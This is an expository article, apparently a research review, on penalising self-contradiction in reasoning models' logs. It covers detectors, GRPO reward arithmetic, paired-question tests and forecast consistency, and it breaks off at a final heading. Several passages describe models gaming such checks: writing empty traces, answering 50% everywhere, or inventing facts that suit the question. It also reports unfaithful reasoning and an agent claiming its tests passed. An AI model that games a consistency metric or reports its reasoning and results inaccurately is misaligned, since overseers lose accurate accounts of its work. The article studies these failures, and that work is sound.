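# Contradiction penalties built from reasoning logs: can a language model be trained not to contradict itself?

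## What counts as a contradiction in a reasoning log

A contradiction penalty is an amount that a training program takes off a language model's reward when the model has committed itself to two statements that cannot both be true. The idea applies to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and so leave a record in which to look for such pairs. Most of the direct experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use small open models. An invented record shows what the experimenters look for:

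> *Question:* A shop receives 4 crates. Each crate holds 3 boxes and each box holds 8 jars. The shop sells 20 jars on the first day. How many jars remain?
>
> 1. There are 4 crates.
> 2. Each crate holds 3 boxes.
> 3. That makes 12 boxes.
> 4. Each box holds 8 jars.
> 5. The shop starts with 12 × 8 = 96 jars.
> 6. It sells 20 of them.
> 7. The rest stay in the shop's 15 boxes.
> 8. 96 − 20 = 76.
>
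> *Answer:* 76

A reasoning log is the whole record, including the question, the reasoning steps, any actions the model took, and the final answer. The trace is only the reasoning steps, here steps 1 to 8. Steps 3 and 7 contradict each other, because the shop cannot have both 12 boxes and 15. The answer relies on the 12 and is right, so a program that checked only the answer would find nothing wrong. Finding the contradiction requires a detector, which is a program or a second model that reads the log and outputs a label or a score for contradiction. The inconsistency rate is the share of responses that a detector labels as contradictory. Research groups define the label differently, so inconsistency rates from two papers are seldom comparable.

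In logic, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, thought this too strict for ordinary language and instead counted pairs that are extremely unlikely to be true together. They also required both sentences to be about the same event. A moon of Pluto about 25 miles across does not contradict a Titan 5,100 km across, and the jar log would contain no contradiction if step 7 had been about the neighbouring shop's 15 boxes. They counted conflicting reports as contradictions too, such as eyewitness accounts that a man jumped a turnstile and leaked documents in which he walked casually into the station. A training penalty should exclude such pairs, because a model that relays both accounts has not contradicted itself. The definition here therefore covers only statements to which the model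 is committed.

*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable working rule, written for a judge of models that answer questions about images. Two passages form a "hard contradiction" if they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and neither is withdrawn or offered only as an alternative. The judge has to point to both passages. One example is a response that counts six circles in a picture, then lists three on the left and four on the right. Another derives x = 3, checks it by substitution, and answers x = 5. Corrections, hedges and results that hold under different stated assumptions do not count, nor does a mistake that conflicts with nothing else in the response. Wang and colleagues score only the response that the user sees, so if the jar trace were in a separate hidden channel and the user received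 just "76", the judge would record no contradiction.

### Five places to look

In the jar log, two steps of the trace contradict each other. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for models that grade reasoning step by step, has a category for this called "step contradiction". A judge following the prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) puts a 1 beside every step that a later step contradicts, unless the model goes back to acknowledge or resolve the conflict. Step 3 would get a 1. If the model had written "15 boxes, no, 12", the judge would class that as backtracking and give it a 0. This exemption matters in training because a penalty on every reversal would punish models for catching their own mistakes.

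The rule is harder to apply to logs from agents, which act and read the results between thoughts. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes how RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent running on the now old GPT-3.5, reported at one iteration that its fix had worked and all tests had passed, and at the next that the bug was still there. If a test had failed in between, the second report would be an update rather than a contradiction.

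A contradiction can also lie between the trace and the final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows a response whose reasoning derives −11 but whose boxed answer is 10, which the answer checker accepts. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) labels such cases "inconsistent", along with traces that offer no real evidence for the answer and responses with no extractable answer. Jia and colleagues do not count responses with no extractable answer towards their rate. The jar log passes on either measure because its trace ends at 76 and its answer is 76, so a detector for this kind of contradiction will miss the 15 boxes.

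A model's stated plan may conflict with what it does, but this is easy to mismeasure. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. A parser that guessed the decision from phrases in the free text found mismatch rates of 26.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It often mistook an option mentioned in passing for the decision, and reading the decision from a labelled line instead lowered the rates to 0.7% and 1.8%. The main problem came earlier in the log, between the reasoning and the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% against a break-even point of 16.7% and restated the rule that it should raise if the gap exceeded five points. It then decided to call and did so, which matched its stated decision but contradicted the rule.

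An agent's actions can follow its plan even when the two rest on contradictory beliefs about the facts. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports on systems in which a planner sets sub-goals and an actor carries them out. The planner and actor disagreed about the current state of the task in 26.5% of cases when Claude Opus 5 filled both roles, and in 41.6% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Even where the actor followed its sub-goals perfectly, 82.9% of cases contained at least one such disagreement. Misread screenshots caused some of the disagreement, since replacing them with structured text cut the rates to 9.6% and 2.5%. For Opus 5, the disagreement rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than the rate from repeated sampling within each role, so random variation between samples does not account for it.

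Some contradictions appear only when two logs lie side by side. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately asked the reverse. It answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning about hemispheres. It answered No to the reverse in 126 of 200, and in the example they print the trace now argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either trace looks passable alone. The same test works only for questions where the reversed version must have the opposite answer, so the researchers filtered out ambiguous pairs. (Repeated attempts at one and the same question can disagree as well, which is what majority voting exploits by keeping the most frequent answer.)

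The last place a contradiction can occur is between turns of a conversation, where the research is oldest. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) defined the task as deciding whether the latest utterance contradicts anything earlier in the dialogue. In one of its examples, a chatbot introduces itself as a stay-at-home mom, then replies that it has no kids yet when its partner asks how many it has. More recent tests include subtler shifts. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test judges, includes an assistant that first calls something the primary factor and later one of several factors. Strictly speaking, those two claims are compatible, because a primary factor can be one of several, so a detector tuned to catch them would be penalising a change of emphasis.

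### Why a reward for the answer leaves the trace unsupervised

To train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, developers give it problems with known answers, have it write a trace and an answer for each, and score the result with a number called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model to make high-reward text more probable. Developers typically prompt the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers, as in the prompt printed in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). A program can then extract the answer and compare it with the known one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this check is brittle because a correct answer in an unexpected format may score 0.

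Most of the experiments on contradiction use GRPO, group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the method grades each attempt against the others. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the grade, or advantage, of attempt *i* as

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

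with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimiser makes the first sort of text more likely and the second less.

That one number scales the update for every token (word or word fragment) of the attempt, including the trace, so the optimiser changes how the model writes traces using a signal that comes entirely from the answer. The jar log with its 15 boxes gets the same reward as a clean log. Huang and colleagues point out that this can reinforce the wrong things. When sound reasoning ends in a slip, the negative advantage penalises all of the reasoning. Training also reinforces flawed reasoning that reaches the right option, along with whatever shortcut found that option.

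The model writes its answer after the trace, so a better trace should make a right answer more likely. This puts some indirect pressure on the model to write good traces, but only to the extent that the answer depends on the trace. Cao and colleagues found that among inconsistent responses, the final answer was right more often than the one the trace pointed to, which suggests the models reached it some other way.

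### Detectors, the penalty and the four outcomes

To supervise the trace directly, the training program has to score it automatically. One way is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "the shop has 12 boxes" entails "the shop has more than ten boxes", contradicts "the shop has 15 boxes", and is neutral towards "the boxes are blue". Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier for this, with the question and trace as premise and the final answer as hypothesis. They check only whether the trace entails the answer, so neutral pairs fail, and a trace that ends without reaching a conclusion counts against the model. Nie and colleagues instead reduced the three labels to contradiction and non-contradiction, which lets neutral pairs pass.

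The other way is to use a language model as a judge, which receives the log with written instructions and returns a label or a score. A judge can apply long rules like those of Wang and colleagues, including their exemptions. But it takes more computation per log, and a training run produces many logs.

Whatever the detector, the general form of the penalty is

total reward = task reward − λ × contradiction score

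where the score runs from 0 to 1. A consistency reward is the same signal with the sign reversed. Jia and colleagues use this form with a plus sign and a broader score for the quality of the reasoning, and set λ to 1.

The weight λ sets how much a contradiction reduces the reward, relative to the reward for a right answer. At 0, the model trains on answers alone. At 0.3, a contradiction that is certain takes away three tenths of the reward for a right answer. At 1, a contradictory right answer earns no more than a consistent wrong one, and above 1 it earns less. A penalty also can't teach the model by itself. *RLVP* (2026), on penalties for agents' actions, describes how a model trained only with a penalty drifts into behaviour that avoids the penalty and accomplishes nothing. A model penalized only for contradictions could similarly write one-line traces, which contain nothing to contradict.

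Crossing consistency with correctness gives four outcomes. The jar problem can produce all of them:

| Outcome | What the log contains | Reward for the answer alone | Reward with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 12 boxes throughout, answer 76 | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent and correct | 12 boxes, later 15, answer 76 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Consistent and wrong | 15 boxes throughout, answer 100 | 0 | 0 |
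| Inconsistent and wrong | 12 boxes, later 15, answer 100 | 0 | −0.3 |

A consistent error is a wrong response that is consistent both within itself and with related answers. No contradiction reveals the error, so a reader who doesn't know the correct answer has little reason to doubt it.

λ is a coarser control than it appears in the table. Under GRPO, the model normally learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) explains that identical rewards make every advantage zero, however much the traces differ. With the penalty, the rewards can differ, so the model can learn from the group. Suppose four of eight wrong attempts are contradictory. The rewards are 0 and −λ, with a mean of −λ/2 and a standard deviation of λ/2, so the consistent attempts get an advantage of +1 and the contradictory ones −1. Because λ cancels out, the optimiser pushes just as hard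 at 0.03 as at 0.3, unless λ is so small that the constant in the denominator dominates. On these problems, it can push only towards a consistent wrong answer. Cao and colleagues report a related effect late in training, when attempts at a problem tend to be all correct or all wrong and the consistency signal can dominate.

The formula favours any repair that removes the contradiction equally, whether or not it corrects the answer. Suppose a log has 12 boxes in step 3, 15 in step 5, and the answer 100. Changing the 15 to 12 removes the contradiction and corrects the answer. Changing the 12 to 15 also removes the contradiction, but it leaves the answer wrong and makes the trace support it. The contradiction score is zero in both cases. Only the task reward distinguishes them, and only on problems with a known answer. So we can conclude little from a falling inconsistency rate unless we also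 know which of the four cells the formerly contradictory responses move into.

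## What a contradiction reveals about error

We can work out exactly how contradiction relates to error in one simple case, where a model answers a yes/no question and its negation. Suppose we ask it in separate conversations whether 97 is prime and whether 97 is not prime. If it answers Yes to one and No to the other, its answers are consistent, and they are either both right or both wrong. If it gives the same answer to both, it has contradicted itself, and exactly one answer is wrong.

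Over many such pairs, let *a* be the share with both answers right, *b* the share with both wrong and *c* the share that are contradictory, so that a + b + c = 1. The error rate per answer is then

e = b + c/2

Without an answer key, we can't tell *a* from *b*, but we can still count *c*. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of pairs must get at least 10% of its answers wrong. Its error rate could be as high as 90% if both answers are wrong in all the remaining pairs.

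Now suppose that training removes every contradiction, leaves the other pairs alone, and settles a share *q* of the contradictory pairs on the truth. The rest become pairs with both answers wrong, so

e′ = b + c(1 − q)

and the change in the error rate is

e′ − e = c(1/2 − q)

Error falls only if *q* is above one half. With a = 0.70, b = 0.10 and c = 0.20, the error rate starts at 0.20 and the results are:

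| Share settled on the truth (q) | Error before | Error after | Lower bound before | Lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 |

All three rows have zero contradictions, so counting contradictions alone would not show that the model makes more errors in the last row than before, all of them now consistent.

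A contradiction penalty doesn't determine *q*, because changing either answer satisfies it. If the model usually gets the fact right and erred only because of how one question was worded, *q* should be high. If its answers are guesses, *q* will be about one half, and training will remove the contradictions that reveal the guessing without reducing the errors. A widespread misconception could push *q* below one half (majority voting similarly works only when the right answer is the more likely one). The same issue arises when a trace contradicts its answer. Cao and colleagues found that the answer was right more often than the trace, so a model that always changed its answer to match the trace would become less accurate.

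The derivation assumes that the two questions are true opposites, that each has one right answer, and that the model always answers Yes or No. It also assumes that training doesn't change the answers to consistent pairs. This is the least safe assumption, since an optimiser changes weights that the model uses for every question. If training turned 5% of the right pairs into wrong ones, the error rate would rise by 0.035, cancelling more than half of the improvement in the first row.

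With more than two possible answers, both sides of a contradiction can be wrong. A model given the jar problem in two wordings might answer 100 and 64, when the right answer is 76. The lower bound of c/2 still holds, because at least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong. But if *w* is the share of contradictory pairs with both answers wrong, the error rate is b + c(1 + w)/2. If the model resolves these pairs by keeping one of its two answers, its error rate on them doesn't change. Its overall error rate then falls only if it picks the right answer in more than half of the remaining contradictory pairs. It could do better by working out a third answer, but the penalty doesn't particularly encourage this.

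### Reversed questions in practice

Arcuschin and colleagues, who supplied the Ajay River example, ran a similar test with reversed comparisons ("Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?") instead of negations. They filtered out ambiguous pairs and required the two values to differ by at least 5% of the property's range. The latest version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has 4,834 pairs on topics such as book lengths, film release dates and the latitudes of US counties. The researchers chose fairly obscure items to make the questions hard. They collected ten answers to each question from 15 models, which date from 2024 to mid-2025 and are all now old.

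They did not count every contradiction. A pair had to meet three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that whole group of questions (say, all those asking which of two books is shorter) leaned towards Yes or towards No by at least five points.
- The version it did worse on was the one where the right answer went against that lean.

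The resulting rates therefore measure systematic contradiction and would not capture occasional, random contradictions. The table gives the rates for six of the models, with the share of each model's flagged pairs that showed each of three patterns. A pair can show more than one pattern.

| Model | Flagged pairs | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
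| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% | 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The lowest rate was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. I would not read much into differences between rates this low.

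The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, which is higher than the best models' total contradiction rate. Ambiguity had a large effect in earlier versions of the paper, which used looser filtering and reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

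Changed facts are the clearest case of a contradiction that can't be found by checking a single trace. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*, it put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages every time. Asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it usually put that book at over 800 pages and answered Yes. Asked the reverse, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages and again answered Yes. Each trace is consistent with itself and with its answer, so a detector that checks one log at a time would give both a contradiction score of zero. The same model also had US zip codes rising from west to east in some answers, and from east to west in answers to the reversed question.

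In a flipped-answer pair, the model reasons the same way about both versions of the question but fails to reverse its Yes or No, so one answer conflicts with its own trace. A detector that compares the trace with the answer could catch this conflict, which appeared in most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's flagged pairs, but it would miss nearly all of DeepSeek R1's. The classification is rough because the automatic raters that sorted the pairs agreed only moderately on the finer categories.

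Two models with broadly similar accuracy on these questions also differed in how often they contradicted themselves. The rate was 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and 0.45% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. In terms of the derivation, two models can have a similar *e* and a very different *c*.

Some of the contradictions seem to come from missing knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered in 25 of 25 attempts that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and changed the other film's date to suit the question. When asked only for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model without extended thinking replied that it had no specific information, while the thinking version gave dates from 1987 to 2013. Training this model to agree with itself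 would make it settle on one invented date and would remove a useful sign that it lacked the information.

Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased the model's rate from 0.04% to 0.25%. It declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of questions with the small budget and on 6.5% with the large one, and the researchers found that it sometimes invented reasons for a Yes or a No in the longer traces. Offering "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate for four of the five models tested, though GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 13.49% to 12.81%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly.

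Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalising a model in training for giving the same answer to both versions of a question, but they did not test it. The derivation shows that such a test would have to report the error rate before and after, or *q* itself, as well as the drop in contradictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which checks models' explanations through counterfactual experiments, describes traces that leave out an important part of the decision. Paired questions would still not expose such an omission, because it gives a detector no statement to compare.

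### Inconsistent forecasts and what they cost

Forecasts are a natural place to use contradiction as a sign of error, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models for contradictions wherever people cannot verify the output directly, as with predictions or a chess program's judgement of a position. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives both an event and its negation a 60% chance, a trader can sell the model a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if it wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the event happens.

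Their actual measure supposes a market maker that adjusts its prices as people trade. For a probability *p* on the event and *n* on its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n))

This measure is zero when *p* and *n* add up to 1. It is about 0.04 for forecasts of 60% and 60%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%. The researchers set 0.01 as the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near certainty. Paleka and colleagues applied the same idea to ten rules of probability, including the rule that the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both.

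To test whether forecasters with more violations are less accurate, the researchers compared violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles. Across forecasters, the correlation between combined violations and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the question set and which of two violation measures they used. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with the Brier score, reaching 0.92 on the platform questions.

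The negation rule, the closest to the yes/no case above, did much worse. Its profit measure correlated with the Brier score at 0.60 on the platform questions but at −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. The researchers also tested few forecasters, and they acknowledge that part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Such a correlation is weak evidence of how making one model more consistent would affect its accuracy.

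Paleka and colleagues tried that too, by adjusting the forecasts rather than retraining the model. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini for the probabilities of a question and a related one, adjusts both so that a trader could not make a guaranteed profit from them, and returns the new forecast for the original question. After four rounds using each question's negation as the related question, failures of the negation check on the news questions fell from 43% to 9%, but failures on the rule for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%. The Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

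The trader's guaranteed profit is also a guaranteed improvement in the forecasts, but only in the two taken together. Under the logarithmic score that the market uses, the adjusted pair scores better in total than the original pair, whatever the outcome. But if GPT-4o-mini is worse at judging the negated question than the original, the adjustment improves the forecast on the negation and worsens the one that the researchers scored.

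Other checks had milder effects. Reconciling each question with a paraphrase improved the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.175, perhaps because this amounts to averaging two forecasts of the same event. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy. They also warned that a model trained on their measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

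A newer experiment that used both outcomes and reasoning had a better result. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, and the nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right, so the repair hurts anyone who needed only that one, but the average squared error over the two still falls from 0.02 to 0.0125. Splitting the difference between probabilities is therefore safer than choosing between a Yes and a No.

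Yuan and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to decide which forecasts to change when they conflict. The model read GPT-5.1's forecasts on a group of related questions and its reasons for each. The training loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, a penalty for inconsistency, and the distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. On later questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

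Two of the methods that Yuan and colleagues compared with their trained model removed all the measured violations. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a language model to reconcile them without any training worsened it by 4.0%. Removing every violation could therefore make forecasts more or less accurate, and the most accurate method left some violations in place. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasons from their trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values.

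## How contradictions are found and scored in logged reasoning

A formula can measure contradiction between forecasts directly, because each forecast is a number attached to a defined event. A reasoning log is prose, so a detector must first identify the claims in it. A complete pipeline splits the log into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, and separates assertions from suppositions. It then chooses pairs of claims, scores each pair for contradiction, and combines the scores into one number. Finally, a person checks a sample. None of the systems described below carries out every step.

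### From sentences to claims

Because one sentence can hold several claims, *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) splits each sentence of a reasoning chain with a program that finds subjects, verbs and objects, then sorts the pieces into premises and a conclusion. "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity keeps the moon in orbit" becomes one premise and one conclusion. *ReCEval* tests whether splitting helps by planting errors, such as negated statements, in correct chains. The measure is Somers' D, which is 1 if every flawed chain scores worse than every clean one and 0 if the score carries no information. On the planted negations, comparing whole sentences gave 0.83 and comparing the extracted claims gave 0.90. Claims taken from the dataset's own annotations gave 0.96, so better splitting would help further.

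The program then has to restore the context of each extracted claim. In the jar log, the shop has 96 jars in step 5 and 76 in step 8. The first figure is from before the sale and the second from after it, but without those times the claims seem to contradict each other. The program also has to replace pronouns, since "it holds 8" could be about a crate or a box, and convert units, since 1.5 kg and 1,500 g are the same weight. Finally, it has to specify what each claim covers. "Boxes hold 8 jars" and "the gift box holds 5" are compatible if the first claim is only about standard boxes. A language model can do this rewriting, but a mistake can create a contradiction that wasn't in the log or hide a real one.

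### Why the worst pair is a bad score for a long trace

An early formula for the next steps comes from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning. They defined a chain's self-consistency as

1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs with j < i

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two steps and p is the probability of contradiction that an NLI classifier assigns to them. (The name is unfortunate, since most researchers use "self-consistency" for majority voting.) The jar trace has eight steps and so 28 pairs. If the classifier gives steps 3 and 7 a probability of 0.95 and every other pair less, the score is 0.05.

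Golovneva and colleagues use a companion score to compare the steps with the text of the problem. They explain that they take the maximum because a contradiction anywhere means the whole argument has failed. Prasad and colleagues follow the same logic. They compare each conclusion with the problem and with every earlier conclusion, keep the highest probability of contradiction, and score the whole chain by its worst step.

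Comparing every pair of steps was reasonable when reasoning traces were short. A GPT-3 example in the ROSCOE paper has five steps, which make ten pairs. But *n* claims make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A trace with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs. If the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, it will raise about 199 false alarms in that trace. If the trace also contains one real contradiction and the classifier finds it, only about one alarm in 200 will be correct.

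| Claims | Pairs | False alarms at a 1% rate | Chance of at least one at 1% | Chance of at least one at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 0.28 | 25% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12 | over 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 199 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 400 | 79,800 | 798 | over 99.9% | 55% |

The last two columns assume the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably cluster around a few badly worded claims. Clustering makes a clean trace somewhat more likely to avoid being flagged, but it doesn't change the expected number of false alarms.

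The maximum depends only on the worst pair, so at a 1% error rate nearly every long trace gets about the same bad score, which cancels out under GRPO. With a much better classifier, one with an error rate of 0.001%, a clean trace of 400 claims is about three times as likely to be penalized as a clean trace of 200. The model can then raise its reward by writing less, whether or not it contradicts itself less.

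Averaging over all pairs doesn't help, because one definite contradiction among 19,900 pairs raises the average by only 0.00005, while the 199 false alarms raise it by 0.01.

Comparing fewer pairs works better. Suppose the 200 claims are about 20 quantities, with ten claims on each. Comparing only claims about the same quantity leaves 20 × 45 = 900 pairs and about nine false alarms. A search program could instead retrieve the five earlier claims most similar to each new one, which leaves 985 pairs. A slower, more careful judge can then review the few pairs that the classifier flags. If that judge wrongly confirms one false alarm in 20, fewer than one remains per trace on average, and the number of confirmed contradictions becomes a usable score.

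A crude filter that pairs steps by shared words would miss the contradiction between "The stockroom is empty" and "76 jars remain". Comparing only neighbouring steps takes even less computation, but Prasad and colleagues found that it weakens the score. On planted negations, Somers' D was 0.79 when they compared each conclusion with only the previous step, 0.84 with the previous two, and 0.90 with all previous steps.

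Some contradictions also appear only when three or more statements are taken together. A log could state that the shop has 12 boxes, that every box holds 8 jars, and that the boxes hold 100 jars in total. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A detector that compares statements in pairs would have to combine the first two into "the boxes hold 96 jars" before it could find the conflict.

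### Classifiers and judges

An NLI classifier takes the least compute of any detector and gives a probability for each pair of statements, but looking for contradictions catches only a few kinds of error. In the *ReCEval* tests, the comparison with earlier statements scored 0.90 on planted negations, 0.14 on planted hallucinations and 0.16 on swapped terms. An invented fact usually contradicts nothing else in the chain. Prasad and colleagues caught most of the hallucinations with a different check, which tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

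The classifier-based correctness score is also weak on arithmetic. It reached only 0.24 on arithmetic errors in school maths problems whose solutions people had graded, and the researchers recommend using a calculator for those errors. In a test on 50 chains, replacing the classifier with GPT-3.5 made little difference on planted errors.

The scores were also used to choose answers. An old model, FLAN-T5-XXL, wrote 20 solutions to each school maths problem, and the solution with the best score was kept. Accuracy was 19.0% with ROSCOE's logical scores and 19.6% with ReCEval's correctness score, against 17.3% for the model's single default answer. Choosing solutions with fewer logical faults therefore reduced errors slightly, but the comparison leaves out majority voting over the same 20 solutions.

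The number of pairs matters less if the detector makes only one comparison per log, as with the classifier that Cao and colleagues trained to compare a trace with its answer. Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, use a language model as a judge for the same narrow job. They train a model that answers questions about recordings, with a method called MAPO, and a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct reads each trace and final answer. The prompt tells the judge to output NO in only two cases:

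- The conclusion of the trace disagrees with the final answer.
- The trace is visibly incomplete or cut off.

Otherwise the judge must output YES. The template has no slot for the question, the recording or the correct answer. Xiao and colleagues leave out factual correctness on purpose, so that the judge measures only whether the reasoning is coherent. A separate part of the reward, with twice the weight, covers correct answers. Separating the two is sensible because a judge without access to the recording couldn't reliably check the facts.

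It also means that consistent errors pass. In one example, the model trained with part of the method wrongly concludes that both speakers in a recording sound sad. If its trace and answer agree on this, the judge outputs YES. The jar log also passes, because the prompt contains no instruction to compare steps. The full method improved accuracy on four audio benchmarks, but the main ablations vary other components, not the judge, so the gains are weak evidence about the effect of the consistency reward.

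Finding a contradiction anywhere in a text is much harder for a judge. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, tested this on ContraDoc, a benchmark of documents, some of which contain a contradiction. They scored two open models, both now old, on a yes-or-no task and on a stricter one that also requires the model to point to a contradictory sentence.

| Model and method | Accuracy, yes or no | Accuracy with evidence |
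|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 52.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 62.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, direct answer | 57.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reasoning first | 56.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after training | 60.9% | 51.1% |

The reported precision and recall imply that about half the documents contain a contradiction, so a coin flip would score about 50% on the first task. They also imply that the trained Llama model wrongly flagged roughly 43% of the clean documents, and the trained Qwen model roughly 37%. A penalty based on either detector would therefore punish many clean traces.

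The verdicts were also unstable. Across two runs, the untrained Llama model with reasoning was right both times or wrong both times on only 58.5% of documents. Chen and colleagues traced this to the model looking at a different handful of sentences on each run. Reading the whole text at once therefore doesn't remove the problem of pairs, since the model still has to notice the right two sentences. Chen's team trained the models with GRPO and added a reward for mentioning more of the document's sentences while reasoning. For Llama, the share of sentences mentioned rose from about 25% to 85%, and agreement between runs on the yes-or-no task rose to 72.3%. Outputs averaged 809 words, compared with 486 after training without that reward.

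Larger and newer models should do better, and results on a neighbouring task suggest that they do. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, asked models to find the first wrong step in a trace:

| Model | Tracking shuffled objects | Matching brackets | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 17.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 82.9% | 15.2% | 2.8% |
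| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.8% | 38.1% | 50.8% |
| o3 | 92.0% | 88.7% | 64.3% |

Xiao and colleagues use the model in the second row as their judge. It may be good enough for comparing a conclusion with an answer, but I wouldn't trust it to check steps against each other without first testing it on the same type of trace. Even o3, which is no longer new, missed the first mistake in more than a third of the word-sorting traces.

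### Running the program instead

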